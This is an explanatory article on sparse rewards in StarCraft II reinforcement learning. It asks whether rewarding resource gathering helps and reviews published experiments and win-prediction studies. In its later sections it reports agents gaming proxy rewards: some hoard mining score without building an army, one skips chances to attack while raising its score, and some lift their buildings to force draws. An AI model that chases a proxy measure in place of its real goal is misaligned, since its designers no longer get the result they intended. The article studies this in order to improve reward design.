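# Sparse rewards in StarCraft-style games, and whether rewarding resource gathering solves them

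## The game, and what makes a win-or-lose reward sparse

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. StarCraft II, a strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, is a standard example because the agent receives a win-or-lose reward only once, at the end of the game, after well over a thousand decisions.

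A common proposal is to reward the agent during the game for things that good players do, especially gathering resources. The objection is that good players do not open new bases on a fixed schedule. Whether to open a second base three minutes into a game depends on what the opponent is preparing, which is mostly hidden, and the agent's own stock of resources carries no information about it. The question is whether rewarding resource gathering, or similar intermediate goals, solves the sparse-reward problem in these games, or helps only with the easier decisions and leaves those that depend on a hidden opponent as hard as before.

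### How a match goes

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so players can act at any time instead of taking turns. In the usual format, two players start at different places on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and fighting units. Particular buildings produce particular units, so a player has to gather minerals and put up the right buildings before producing an army. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Robertson and Watson, 2014) notes that matches between people often end sooner, because a player who sees no way to win concedes.

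Most of the strategy arises because a player can spend each mineral only once. An expansion, which is a new base at a second resource site, costs resources now and raises income later. For Terran, one of the game's three races, the main building of a new base costs 400 minerals, the price of eight marines. Until the investment pays off, the player is weaker than an opponent who bought the marines. A rush is an early attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker neglects the economy, builds soldiers at once and tries to win before the opponent's extra income turns into an army. The order in which a player produces buildings and units is called the build order, and experienced players memorize many build orders, much as chess players memorize openings.

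Under a rule called fog of war, players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. To find out which of these is coming, a player has to send a unit to look, which is called scouting. What the scout sees goes out of date, so a scout that dies in the second minute can't show what the opponent is doing in the fourth.

Decisions also vary a lot in how long they take to play out. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues estimate that a player needs about a second to change what a single unit is doing, about 30 seconds to change tactics and about three minutes to change strategy. Their figures are for the original 1998 StarCraft, but the sequel works the same way.

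### The terms

At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. In chess the situation is just the board, but in StarCraft the current view leaves out too much, so the policy has to take account of what the agent saw earlier. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent whose policy takes as input every observation and action since the start of the game.

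The outcome reward is the result itself: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with zero at every step before the end. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), whose *StarCraft II* opened the game to this kind of research, call it "the real reward that we care about". An agent does not maximise the next reward, though. It maximises the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

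Here r is the reward at a step and γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Discounting makes an agent prefer rewards that come sooner and often makes learning steadier. With an outcome reward, every term but the last is zero, so the return is the result multiplied by γ once for each step left before the result.

The value function V(s) is the average return the agent can expect from situation s if it keeps following its current policy. When γ is 1, V(s) equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. For example, if the agent wins 60% of the time from a position, loses 30% and draws the rest, that position has a value of 0.3. Human players make a rough estimate of this value when they decide to concede early.

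### One result for 1,680 decisions

At the speed people normally play, StarCraft II updates 22.4 times a second. Vinyals and colleagues let their 2017 agents act on every eighth update, or nearly three times a second. A ten-minute game then has 13,440 updates and 1,680 decisions, but only one reward that can be nonzero. AlphaStar chooses when to observe the game next, waiting 370 milliseconds on average, so it makes about 1,600 decisions in ten minutes. Games can last an hour, which means 10,080 decisions at the 2017 agents' rate.

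Learning from the result alone is easy in noughts and crosses. Michie (1963), who studied trial-and-error learning in that game, described any such game as a sequence of choices that ends in an outcome with a value attached. StarCraft fits this description too. But the first player in noughts and crosses makes at most five choices, each from at most nine squares, while each choice in the 2017 version of StarCraft II is among roughly a hundred million possible actions.

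The discount factor also matters when the reward comes after a long wait. With γ at 0.99, an ordinary setting in other video games, a win is worth about 0.00000005 at the first decision of a ten-minute game, so the result has almost no effect on how the agent values its opening moves. At 0.999, the same win is worth about 0.19. For AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues left the outcome reward undiscounted so that it would accurately reflect the goal of winning. They also gave the agent extra rewards for following human strategies and a penalty for departing from a policy learned from human games. Removing the discount stops the outcome reward from shrinking with delay, but the agent still gets only one result per game.

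### Never winning, and winning without knowing why

People use "sparse reward" for two different problems, and a remedy for one need not help with the other.

One is exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions to discover which lead to reward. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains a simple method, which is to take the best action found so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This works if random actions occasionally lead to reward. Suppose an agent has to make five choices to win: keep producing workers, build the right building, train soldiers, group them and send the group to the enemy base. If it makes each choice by chance one time in ten, all five happen together in 0.1⁵ of its games, or one in 100,000. At ten minutes a game, that is almost two years of continuous play for one win.

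The sum is crude. An agent gets more than one chance at each choice during a game, which makes one in 100,000 too pessimistic, but winning usually takes far more than five correct choices and they have to come in a workable order, which makes it too optimistic by a margin nobody can state exactly. The exponent is the part to take seriously. Computers run many games at once, and by the account in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) each agent in an early version of that system went through up to 200 years of play. That is about ten million ten-minute games, enough for a hundred or so lucky wins if five choices are necessary. If eight are necessary, the chance of seeing even one win is about one in ten. Until a win comes, the agent has nothing but losses to learn from, and no method of analysing those games, however clever, can extract from them what a win looks like. (The first agents that researchers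 trained on the outcome of the full game did in fact never win.)

Exploration can also fail later, in an agent that wins regularly. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but the policy will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are good, it would have to build them and fly them competently over thousands of steps, which isolated random actions are very unlikely to produce.

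The other problem, credit assignment, arises once the agent has won a game and must work out which of the 1,680 decisions deserve the credit. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. One difficulty they discuss is delay. For example, an expansion may pay for an army several minutes later. Another is that many actions have hardly any influence. In the human games that Vinyals and colleagues collected for their 2017 work, 43% of all actions just moved the camera. A third is that different sequences can lead to the same position. If two players put up the same two buildings in opposite orders and end with the same army, the order deserves no credit.

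Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, compute the return minus the value, Gₜ − V(sₜ), for every decision in a finished game. This difference measures how much better things went than the agent expected. If it is positive, the algorithm makes that action more likely in that situation, and if it is negative, less likely. If the value function is still useless and returns zero everywhere, a win reinforces all 1,680 actions with the same weight, including the blunders. This averages out over many games, because good decisions turn up more often in games the agent wins, but it does so slowly. Say that expanding at a certain moment raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, which would be a sizeable effect for a single decision. Telling the effect of that one decision from luck with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 5,000 games with the expansion and 5,000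 without it.

A good value function speeds up learning a great deal. If its estimate rises from 0 to 0.04 just after the expansion, the agent has evidence that expanding helped without waiting for the game to end. But the agent has to learn the value function from the same win-or-lose results. The 2017 agents learned from stretches of up to 40 decisions, about 14 seconds of play, and used the value function's estimate in place of all later rewards. A ten-minute game contains 42 stretches of that length, and in 41 of them every reward is zero. The result therefore affects what the agent learns about the opening only through the estimates, which are updated backwards from the end a little at a time over many games, and any error in the later estimates is passed back too.

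### The opponent decides how sparse the reward is

The rules fix when the reward arrives, but how much an agent can learn from it depends on the strength of its opponent. If there are no draws, an agent playing an equal wins half its games, so its expected result is zero. Each win is then 1 above the expected result and each loss is 1 below it, and every game changes the policy. Against a far stronger player, the agent has practically no chance of winning. The value function soon learns to predict −1, and the result is −1, so the difference between them, which drives the learning, disappears even though the agent still receives a reward at the end of every game.

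The signal fades gradually as the chance of winning approaches zero or one. At a 1% chance, 99 games in 100 are losses with a surprise of only −0.02, and the agent learns almost entirely from the one win. For some of AlphaStar's training, Vinyals and colleagues therefore drew opponents with a weight of x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent, because they regarded games against much stronger players as wasted. The weight is 0.25 for an equal opponent, about 0.01 for one the agent beats once in a hundred games, and zero for one it always beats, since a certain win is as uninformative as a certain loss.

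A suitable opponent can make even a long game learnable from its result. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a much simpler strategy game than StarCraft. The agent played against itself with only a win-or-loss reward and reached superhuman strength, although its training games averaged about 730 turns. When an agent plays its own copy, every game that somebody wins supplies one +1 and one −1. But an even match doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to play well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers two-player fighting games with the same +1 and −1 at the end, and the standard algorithms did not learn to play those games well from that reward alone. The two studies also differ in their algorithms and in many other ways, so we can't tell whether the games explain the different results.

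An untrained agent has no suitable opponent in StarCraft II. The built-in computer player has ten difficulty levels, and even the easiest follows a handwritten plan that produces an army, so a random policy loses to it or at best survives until time runs out. A copy of the agent would be an equal opponent, but neither player would know how to build an army to destroy the other's buildings, so their games would end in draws, which give a reward of zero.

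## The argument for learning intermediate goals first

An untrained agent can't win a game of StarCraft II, but even random play brings in some minerals. A natural proposal is to have the agent learn to gather resources first and leave winning until later. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Winning requires an army, and an army requires resources.
2. The game measures the agent's resources at every step.
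3. Feedback at every step makes gathering easy to learn.
4. An agent that gathers well is close to one that wins.

If all four are true, the agent can learn most of what it needs from a frequent reward, and it hardly matters that the outcome reward is sparse.

Parts of this reasoning appear in published work. *MSC* (2017), a dataset of human games, describes the goal as gathering resources, constructing buildings, training units and finally destroying the enemy's buildings. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018) come closer to the whole argument in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a win-or-lose reward was too sparse and slowed training, so they rewarded their agent for its lead in supply, the game's measure of how many units a player has. They chose supply because a lead in it often goes with an advantage. But the agent did not learn to gather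 resources. A script assigned its workers to minerals and gas, because the researchers considered that job routine enough to write by hand.

### How much an army requires

The first premise almost follows from the game's rules, although a player can occasionally beat an unprepared opponent by attacking with only the starting workers. But the premise only means that a player needs some resources, not that more is always better. Jay, in *StarCraft bots*, gives the example of the zergling rush, which trades early workers for a few cheap, fast soldiers. Twelve zerglings and the building that produces them cost 500 minerals, not much more than one new Terran base. A player who wins this way has gathered fewer resources than almost any player who loses a long game.

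Resources are also not enough to win, because the player has to spend them on suitable units and send those units to the right place. An agent that has learned to gather has therefore learned only part of what it needs. In the earlier estimate, an agent that had to get five choices right by chance won one game in 100,000. If it has mastered the first choice, producing workers, and is no worse at the rest, it wins one game in 10,000. This cuts the wait for a first win from almost two years of play to about ten weeks.

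However, the agent may well become worse at the other steps. Building a barracks takes a worker away from mining, and sending soldiers across the map brings in no minerals, so rewarding only mining discourages both. If training on gathering halves the chance of each of the other four choices, from one in ten to one in twenty, the agent wins one game in 160,000. It would then take longer to get its first win than an agent that had learned nothing.

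### Four different numbers

The game does report the agent's own minerals and gas at every step, as the second premise requires, but "resources" could mean several different numbers. One is the total mined since the start. Another is the unspent stock, which players call the bank. A third is income, the rate at which minerals are coming in. Finally there is the lead, the agent's figure minus the opponent's. The first three can all favour the player who is about to lose, as in this made-up example:

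| After eight minutes | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals mined in total | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Minerals unspent | 2,500 | 100 |
| Income per minute | 1,000 | 900 |
| Spent on workers and buildings | 2,700 | 2,500 |
| Spent on marines | 800 (16 marines) | 2,400 (48 marines) |

Player A is ahead on total, bank and income. But if B attacks now, A has only 16 marines to stop 48. A's bank would pay for another 50, but each production building makes only one or two marines at a time, so most of them would arrive too late.

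StarCraft II's built-in Blizzard score has the same weakness. It adds up a player's unspent resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Mining raises the score and losing units lowers it, but spending leaves it unchanged, because a 50-mineral marine counts as much as 50 unspent minerals. If neither player has lost anything, A's score is 1,000 points higher than B's. Vinyals and colleagues, who made this score available as a reward in 2017, claimed only that it correlates "to some extent" with winning or losing.

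Erickson and Buro (2014), in *Global State Evaluation in StarCraft*, argue that a player's income and bank of unspent resources should be read together. A good player keeps income high and the bank low, since a low bank shows quick spending. Players have combined the two into a measure called Spending Quotient, which rises with income and falls as the bank grows. Chen, Aitchison and Sweetser, in *Improving StarCraft II Player League Prediction with Macro-Level Features*, used it as one input to a program that predicts a player's skill league. Their program was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the best earlier one.

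The lead is probably the best of the four numbers, but fog of war hides the opponent's half of it from the agent. During training, a designer can still compute a reward from the lead, because the game software has both sides' data. Lee and colleagues did this with supply. In a real match, though, the agent must act without access to the lead.

### Why gathering is harder to learn than it looks

Keeping the starting workers on the minerals is easy to learn from a frequent reward, because the minerals arrive within seconds. Learning to raise income is harder, because the agent has to spend minerals now to gather more later.

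Data from strong human players give an idea of the delay. In *Determinants of victory in Esports*, Białecki, Gajewski and colleagues (2022) analysed 3,719 StarCraft II games that five players in roughly the top 5% had played against opponents of similar strength. The winners averaged 1,621 minerals a minute with 41 workers, or about 40 minerals per worker. (Workers on minerals gathered somewhat more than this, since some of the 41 were gathering gas.) A new worker costs 50 minerals, so it takes about 75 seconds to pay for itself, or more than 200 decisions at the 2017 agents' rate.

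Those agents learned from stretches of 40 decisions, or 14 seconds, in which a new worker gathers about nine minerals. If the reward is the change in the bank, buying a worker costs 50 minerals and returns about nine within the stretch, so it looks like a loss until the value function learns to predict the later income. Rewarding the total mined removes the penalty, but the worker still adds only about nine minerals within the stretch, and fewer once we count the time it takes to produce. An expansion costs eight times as much and takes longer to earn that back. So a resource reward also has a credit-assignment problem, though a milder one than the outcome reward. The problem appeared on a practice map that rewarded only gathering, where just one of the agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained learned to produce more workers.

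### How well the economy predicts the winner

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, that an agent that gathers resources well is close to one that wins. People usually support this premise by pointing out that winners tend to have better economies, and several researchers have measured how strong that tendency is.

Erickson and Buro recorded the state of 391 amateur games of the original StarCraft every ten seconds. All the games were between two Protoss players. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict the winner. Each measurement was the difference between the two players, calculated with full information about both. The economic measurements were the current bank, the average bank and the average income. The table gives the percentage of states in which the model picked the winner, where guessing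 would score 50%.

| Information used | 0–5 min | 5–10 min | 10–15 min | After 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy only | 54.4 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Numbers of each unit and building | 52.0 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 66.5 |
| Share of the map occupied | 51.3 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 71.4 |
| All of these plus measures of skill | 53.8 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 72.6 |

In the first five minutes, when a player has to choose whether to expand early, the economy is the best predictor in the table, but it is barely better than a coin toss. With 391 games, chance alone could account for two or three percentage points. After ten minutes the economy is a useful predictor, but by then units and buildings are better ones. The early economy may still matter, because Erickson and Buro attribute map coverage's success as a late-game predictor partly to a good economy earlier in the game. Some of the economy's effect may therefore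 be counted under map coverage.

Other studies have found similar results. *StarCraft Winner Prediction* (Norouzzadeh Ravari, Bakkes and Spronck, 2016) covered games between all combinations of races and predicted the winner a little over 63% of the time, averaged over all stages of the game. Economic measurements were the strongest predictors.

One much higher figure, 90% accuracy after only ten minutes, is probably misleading. It comes from *Early Prediction of the Winner in StarCraft Matches* (2017), by Álvarez-Caballero, Merelo and colleagues. Their best method finds the three most similar moments in its training data and predicts the result that most of them led to. They say they set aside 30% of the data for testing, but not whether they kept all the moments from each match on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the most similar moment would often come from the same match a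 second or two earlier, and the method would be looking up the result. Erickson and Buro split their data by whole games for this reason. On Álvarez-Caballero and colleagues' data, logistic regression, which can't easily memorise individual matches, was 61% accurate overall.

### From correlation to a reward

Białecki and colleagues predicted the winner with 72.8% accuracy, but they used averages over the whole game, including the end. A losing player often loses workers and bases, so a low average income can be a result of losing as well as a cause. Winners also had slightly higher skill ratings, and skill could improve both their economy and their fighting.

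The detailed results show that such numbers would make poor instructions. With the other measurements held fixed, a typical-sized increase in income (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of winning by 5.0, but the same increase in the bank multiplied them by only 1.1. Winners had more workers than losers on average (41.1 against 37.8), yet with everything else fixed, more workers went with lower odds of winning. This is because income was also held fixed, and extra workers who bring in no extra income are wasted. The result doesn't mean that a player with a weak economy should stop making workers.

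What a study counts as economic also matters. Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022) report in *SC2EGSet* good predictions for tournament games "from economic indicators only", but these indicators mostly record who won the fights. After removing weak and redundant measurements, they kept eight basic ones, which describe minerals destroyed, meaning the value of the soldiers, workers and bases that each side lost or killed.

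A more basic difficulty is that the people in all these games were trying to win. They gathered minerals to spend them, so the data measure how often players with a high income win when they spend it sensibly. To evaluate the argument, we need to know how often an agent would win if it raised its income because we rewarded it for doing so. We can't learn that from game records, since hardly anyone plays a ranked game just to accumulate minerals.

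In Białecki and colleagues' study of strong players, the highest average bank, 8,770 minerals, belonged to a winner. The game was probably long, and the player had probably reached the limit on army size and had little left to buy. An agent with the same bank and no army would lose to the first serious attack. When Vinyals and colleagues rewarded agents for the Blizzard score, most of them just kept the starting workers mining, which earns points but is very unlikely to win a game.

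### Four uses of an intermediate goal

"Learn to gather first" can mean at least four things. All of them depend on the premise that resources are necessary for winning, since otherwise there would be no reason to choose gathering, but they depend on the other premises to different degrees.

The most direct use is to add a reward for each mineral the agent gathers to the outcome reward, and have the agent maximise the sum. This needs all four premises, and the last must hold even when the agent gathers for its own sake, so that gathering still leads towards winning. How much this last condition matters depends on the size of the added reward and on whether the designer later removes it.

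Lee and colleagues went further and replaced the outcome reward altogether. If dₜ is the agent's supply minus the enemy's at step t, their reward was

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₋₁

Both players start level, so over a whole game these rewards add up to the final difference in supply. That difference includes the enemy's losses, so the agent gains by fighting well, which is a clear advantage over counting minerals. But maximizing the difference isn't the same as winning. If the enemy has nothing left at the end, and ignoring discounting, an agent that wins by a rush with a supply of 20 collects 20 points, while one that wins a long game with a supply of 150 collects 150. Even so, the approach worked quite well. With both players using the Zerg race, the agent won 94% of its games with fog of war and 87% without it against the built-in player at the fifth of its ten levels. We can't credit the reward alone,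 because scripts managed the workers and controlled units in battle, and the first two minutes followed a build order copied from human players.

Gathering can also be a separate practice task. The agent trains on a small map where only gathering is rewarded, then moves to the full game, where the reward depends on the outcome. Vinyals and colleagues built seven such mini-games, partly as steps towards the full game. One rewards gathering minerals and gas, and another rewards producing marines and limits the agent to the actions that task requires. Because the gathering reward stops when practice ends, it doesn't matter whether hoarding correlates with winning. But gathering must be learnable, and the skill must carry over to a map where someone is attacking. The agent must also keep the skill long enough to win some games, since the full game doesn't reward it until then.

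As a sub-policy, gathering is one of several skills that a higher-level controller can use. The sub-policy needs a measurable goal that it can learn, but gathering well no longer has to bring the agent close to winning, because the controller decides when to gather and when to fight. The controller also makes far fewer decisions. In Lee and colleagues' agent, the part that chose what to build acted once every five seconds. After the two-minute scripted opening, that makes 96 decisions in a ten-minute game, compared with 1,680 for the 2017 agents.

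Fewer decisions make exploration and credit assignment easier, but the hard decisions remain. The controller still has to choose when to expand, which depends on an opponent it mostly can't see. The parts also have to share the same minerals. Ontañón and colleagues noted in 2013 that most StarCraft programs already divided the game into smaller problems this way, and that it was a significant challenge to coordinate the parts and decide which of them got the resources.

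Using resource counts as a prediction target requires the fewest assumptions, since the game only has to measure resources. For example, the agent might learn to predict how many minerals it will have in a minute, using part of the same neural network that chooses its actions. To predict well, the network has to detect things like workers and bases, which is also useful for playing. A correct prediction of zero minerals is as good as a correct prediction of 5,000, so the agent has no incentive to hoard.

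Networks can also learn to predict the winner. Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 human games to predict the result from what a player could observe, which produces a value function before the agent has won a game. *Carefully Structured Compression* (Ferenczi, Newbury and colleagues, 2024) improved on their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, with a different dataset and network. With such a value function, an agent could learn that its expansion was a good idea long before the game ends. But a position's value depends on who plays on from it. With a large economy at eight minutes, a human who knows how to turn it into an army may have a 60% chance of winning, while an agent that has never built an army may have almost none.

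## What agents learned when they were rewarded for resources

In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind and Blizzard trained agents on the full game of StarCraft II, some with the outcome reward and others with the Blizzard score. The opponent, map and learning algorithm were the same for both, so the experiment is close to a direct test of whether rewarding resources helps. No agent learned to win a game with either reward, but the agents failed in different ways.

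### The 2017 experiment

The agents played against the easiest built-in opponent. Both sides played Terran on a map from ranked matches, and a game still going after 30 minutes counted as a draw. The agents saw simplified images of the map and the screen, and numbers such as their mineral count. They acted much as a person does with a mouse, selecting a unit, choosing a command and clicking on a location.

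Vinyals and colleagues tried three neural networks. The first came from earlier work on Atari video games, and it condenses the images into a short list of numbers before it picks a place to click. The second keeps the layout of the images throughout, so it can pick the place directly from them. The third adds a memory to the second. All three learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method. Such methods are sensitive to settings like the size of each adjustment, so the researchers trained each network 100 times with randomly chosen settings and reported the best run. Each run lasted 600 million decisions, or nearly seven years of play at human speed.

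Seven years of play is about 119,000 games if every game goes to the time limit. By the earlier estimate, an agent that needs five lucky choices wins one game in 100,000, so a whole run might contain one win, or a few if most games ended early. It isn't surprising that the agents with the outcome reward never found a workable strategy.

The most successful agent, which used the full-layout network without memory, often avoided losing by flying away. Terran buildings can fly, so it lifted its buildings out of the enemy's range and often survived until time ran out, which ended the game in a draw. The outcome reward is higher for a draw than for a loss, so this was an improvement by that measure. But it didn't lead toward winning, because a barracks can't train soldiers while it is flying. Constant draws also give an agent as little to learn from as constant losses.

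The agents rewarded with the Blizzard score mostly kept their starting workers mining. They built no further units or buildings.

### Why doing nothing is a local optimum

The reward at each step was the change in the Blizzard score since the previous step. The table shows how some common events affect it.

| Event | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A worker brings in 5 minerals | +5 |
| The agent pays 50 minerals for a worker or a marine | 0 |
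| The agent pays 150 minerals for a barracks | 0 |
| The agent loses a marine | −50 |
| The agent kills an enemy marine | 0 |

Mining is the only event here that raises the score. Vinyals and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with the score, so the agent got nothing for winning. An agent that destroyed its opponent after eight minutes would end the game and lose 22 minutes of mining, so it would score more by leaving a harmless opponent alive.

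None of the agents got far enough to face that choice, because they were also bad at raising the score. Building more workers would have brought in more minerals, but most agents never built any. They were stuck at a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be much better.

Results from a practice map that rewards only gathering suggest how the agents learned this behavior. A policy that picked valid actions at random averaged 12 points on that map, while agents that just kept the starting workers busy averaged about 3,350. Random actions evidently pull workers off the minerals, so a new agent can improve most by leaving them alone, which is easy to learn.

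From then on, most of the unfamiliar actions that the agent tries will still do harm. To gain from a new worker, it has to select its main building, order the worker, wait about 12 seconds and then send the worker to the minerals. Completing only part of this sequence gains nothing, and even the full sequence brings in its first minerals only near the end of the 14 seconds that the agents learned from. Training soldiers is even less promising. A worker that spends 46 seconds building a barracks misses about 30 minerals of mining, and the agent makes up for this loss only if marines from the barracks later save something from destruction.

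### Two economic tasks with no enemy

Two mini-games in the same study, CollectMineralsAndGas (the gathering task) and BuildMarines (the marine task), test whether the agents would have learned to run an economy if nobody had attacked them. *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment*, a collection of such maps, lists their time limits as 420 and 900 seconds, respectively.

The table gives average scores. For the trained networks, these are the averages of the best of the 100 runs.

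| Player | CollectMineralsAndGas | BuildMarines |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | under 1 |
| Random search | 2,318 | 8 |
| Atari network | 3,356 | under 1 |
| Full-layout network | 3,978 | 3 |
| Full-layout network with memory | 3,351 | 6 |
| DeepMind game tester (novice) | 6,880 | 138 |
| Professional-level player (grandmaster) | 7,566 | 133 |

The best agent scored 3,978, about half of the grandmaster's 7,566, and was the only one that learned to produce more workers. The other two networks' nearly identical averages are therefore roughly what the starting workers collect by themselves. Measured from that baseline, the best agent closed about 15% of the gap to the grandmaster.

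The rest of the gap is hard to close because even an agent that only gathers has to give up some mining now to mine more later. In a standard game, Terran starts with 12 workers and has room for 15 units. After three more workers, the player needs a supply depot, which costs 100 minerals and keeps a worker from mining for about 21 seconds. The task counts everything collected, so spending minerals doesn't lower the score, but lost mining does. Building a second base occupies a worker for more than a minute, which loses about 50 minerals, and the base brings in nothing until the agent sends workers to mine there. For a minute or two, an agent that expands has a slightly lower score than an identical agent that doesn't.

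This task is the easiest version of the decision to expand. There is no opponent to scout or to attack while expanding leaves the player temporarily weak, so we could calculate the best moment to expand from prices and mining rates alone. The agents received a reward for every mineral and still didn't learn to play the task well. Vinyals and colleagues credit the best agent's extra income to additional workers and don't mention a second base.

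Results on BuildMarines were much worse, even with its restricted set of actions. The researchers called it the most strategically demanding of the mini-games and perhaps the closest to the full game. *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later used it as a first test for the same reason, since the agent has to balance gathering against production.

A reward for marines is itself sparse. Before it can train its first marine, the agent has to build a supply depot and then a barracks. Construction and training take about 85 seconds even if the agent makes no mistakes, and in that time it makes about 240 decisions without any reward. That is six times as long as the 40-decision stretches the agents learned from.

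Random search did better on this task than any of the trained networks. It generates many untrained networks, plays 20 games with each and keeps the one with the highest average, without learning from individual decisions. It does better than random actions because an untrained network with nearly fixed responses acts the same way each time a situation recurs, and a few such networks happen to repeat something useful. Training should have improved on this but didn't, which suggests that A3C could learn very little from the marine reward. *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II*, an independent attempt with the same algorithm in 2018, recorded a best score of 0 on the task.

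The two tasks show that moving an intermediate goal closer to winning brings back some of the sparseness the goal was supposed to remove. Minerals arrive every few seconds, but gathering them is only an early step toward winning. Marines are much closer to winning, so an agent has to do more things right before it produces its first one.

Later networks did better with the same kind of practice. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent with an added component that works out how objects on the screen relate to one another. The agent set new records on six of the seven mini-games and beat the grandmaster on four, so at least some of the 2017 shortfall came from the networks and their training. But in 2019, *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* still described BuildMarines as an open challenge for standard algorithms because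 of its very sparse reward.

### When the score rises but the agent doesn't win

Pang, Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University (2018) trained agents that won a simplified version of the full game. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, their agent played Protoss against the built-in Terran player on a small map. It could train only two kinds of soldier and could not open a second base.

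They also replaced mouse clicks with macro-actions, short sequences of actions that the agent chooses as one. They found these by searching recordings of expert games for common sequences, such as selecting a worker, ordering a building and sending the worker back to mine. This cut the number of possible actions from hundreds to dozens. Every eight seconds a controller decided whether to work on the base or fight, and a separate sub-policy for that job then picked one macro-action a second.

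Macro-actions had a large effect even before any training. A later paper, *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022), reports that an agent picking macro-actions at random won 3% of its games against level 7, the strongest built-in player that doesn't cheat, compared with none without macro-actions. Winning 3% of games still makes for a sparse reward, but it is enough for learning to start.

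Pang and colleagues compared three rewards: the game's outcome, the Blizzard score and a handcrafted reward of their own. When they trained an agent on the Blizzard score against a level 2 opponent, a higher score sometimes did not bring a higher win rate. The agent could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base while trying to raise its score, and so miss its best opportunity to win. Unlike the 2017 agents, this one could build an army and use it, so a lack of skill doesn't explain its failure to attack.

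The problem appeared especially at low difficulty levels. A plausible reason is that a weak opponent rarely punishes waiting. Against a strong one, an agent that neglects its army soon loses buildings and workers, which lowers both its score and its chance of winning.

The handcrafted reward avoided hoarding by counting what the agent had built, up to a limit. The researchers set the limits at the averages from expert games: 16 workers, 40 soldiers, 5 of the buildings that train soldiers, 8 of those that raise the supply limit, and 2 each of two other buildings. The agent gained a point for each unit or building up to these limits and lost a point for each one beyond them. It also gained 50 points for a win, lost 50 for a defeat, and lost 10 for every minute of play.

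These reward values build in a good deal of strategy. Sixteen workers is about as many as can usefully mine the minerals at one base, and the agent gets no points for a second base. The time penalty is so severe that, leaving aside the points for units and buildings, a win after 15 minutes scores −100, the same as a loss after five. This encourages quick attacks, and the agent did learn to rush, although Liu and colleagues attribute that to its having only two basic kinds of soldier. In another test, they gave the agent five points for each Stalker, one of these two kinds. It learned to gather a large force of Stalkers before attacking. This beat a level 2 opponent, but it was less effective than rushing when the opponent was stronger.

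With the handcrafted reward and progressively harder opponents in training, the best version won 93% of its games at level 7. The outcome reward worked about as well at low levels but relatively poorly at level 7. Pang and colleagues also tried selected parts of the Blizzard score, including idle time for workers, the total value of units and buildings, and the value of what the agent had destroyed. These worked only slightly worse than the handcrafted reward, so the single total misled the agent even though the individual measurements were useful.

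### Why the same group went back to winning and losing

Four years later, the group dropped the handcrafted reward and used only the outcome reward. Liu and colleagues worried that a handcrafted reward could teach behaviour they didn't want, or lead the agent to collect reward instead of winning. They wanted to beat levels 8 to 10, where the built-in player cheats. At level 8 it can see what the agent sees, at level 9 it gets extra resources, and at level 10 it has both advantages.

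The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Agent | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of control, handcrafted reward, trained up to level 7 | 74 | 71 | 43 |
| Three layers, outcome reward, trained at each level | 79 | 87 | 86 |
| Improved three layers, outcome reward, tuned settings | 96 | 97 | 94 |

The reward was only one of several changes. Unlike the old agent, the new ones had trained against cheating opponents. Liu and colleagues also split the work on the base between one network for buildings and another for workers and soldiers. They report that using only the extra layer or only the outcome reward gave worse results than before. The improved agent could alternate quickly between fighting and producing soldiers, played more games before each update and had a stronger incentive to try unfamiliar actions.

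The figures in the middle row are probably a little high. Training was erratic, so the researchers saved the agent only when its win rate beat the previous best. The best of several hundred noisy measurements is likely to include some luck. Luck can't explain a rise from 43% to 86% at level 10, but it could account for much of the rise from 74% to 79% at level 8.

The outcome reward seems to have failed at level 7 in 2018 and succeeded at level 10 in 2022. Training length may explain part of the difference. The published comparison at level 7 covers only 50 training rounds of 100 games each. The first agent to reach 86% at level 10 needed 636 rounds, and Liu and colleagues note that learning from the outcome was slower at first. A handcrafted reward that gives an agent a head start will look better in a short comparison, whichever reward is better in the end.

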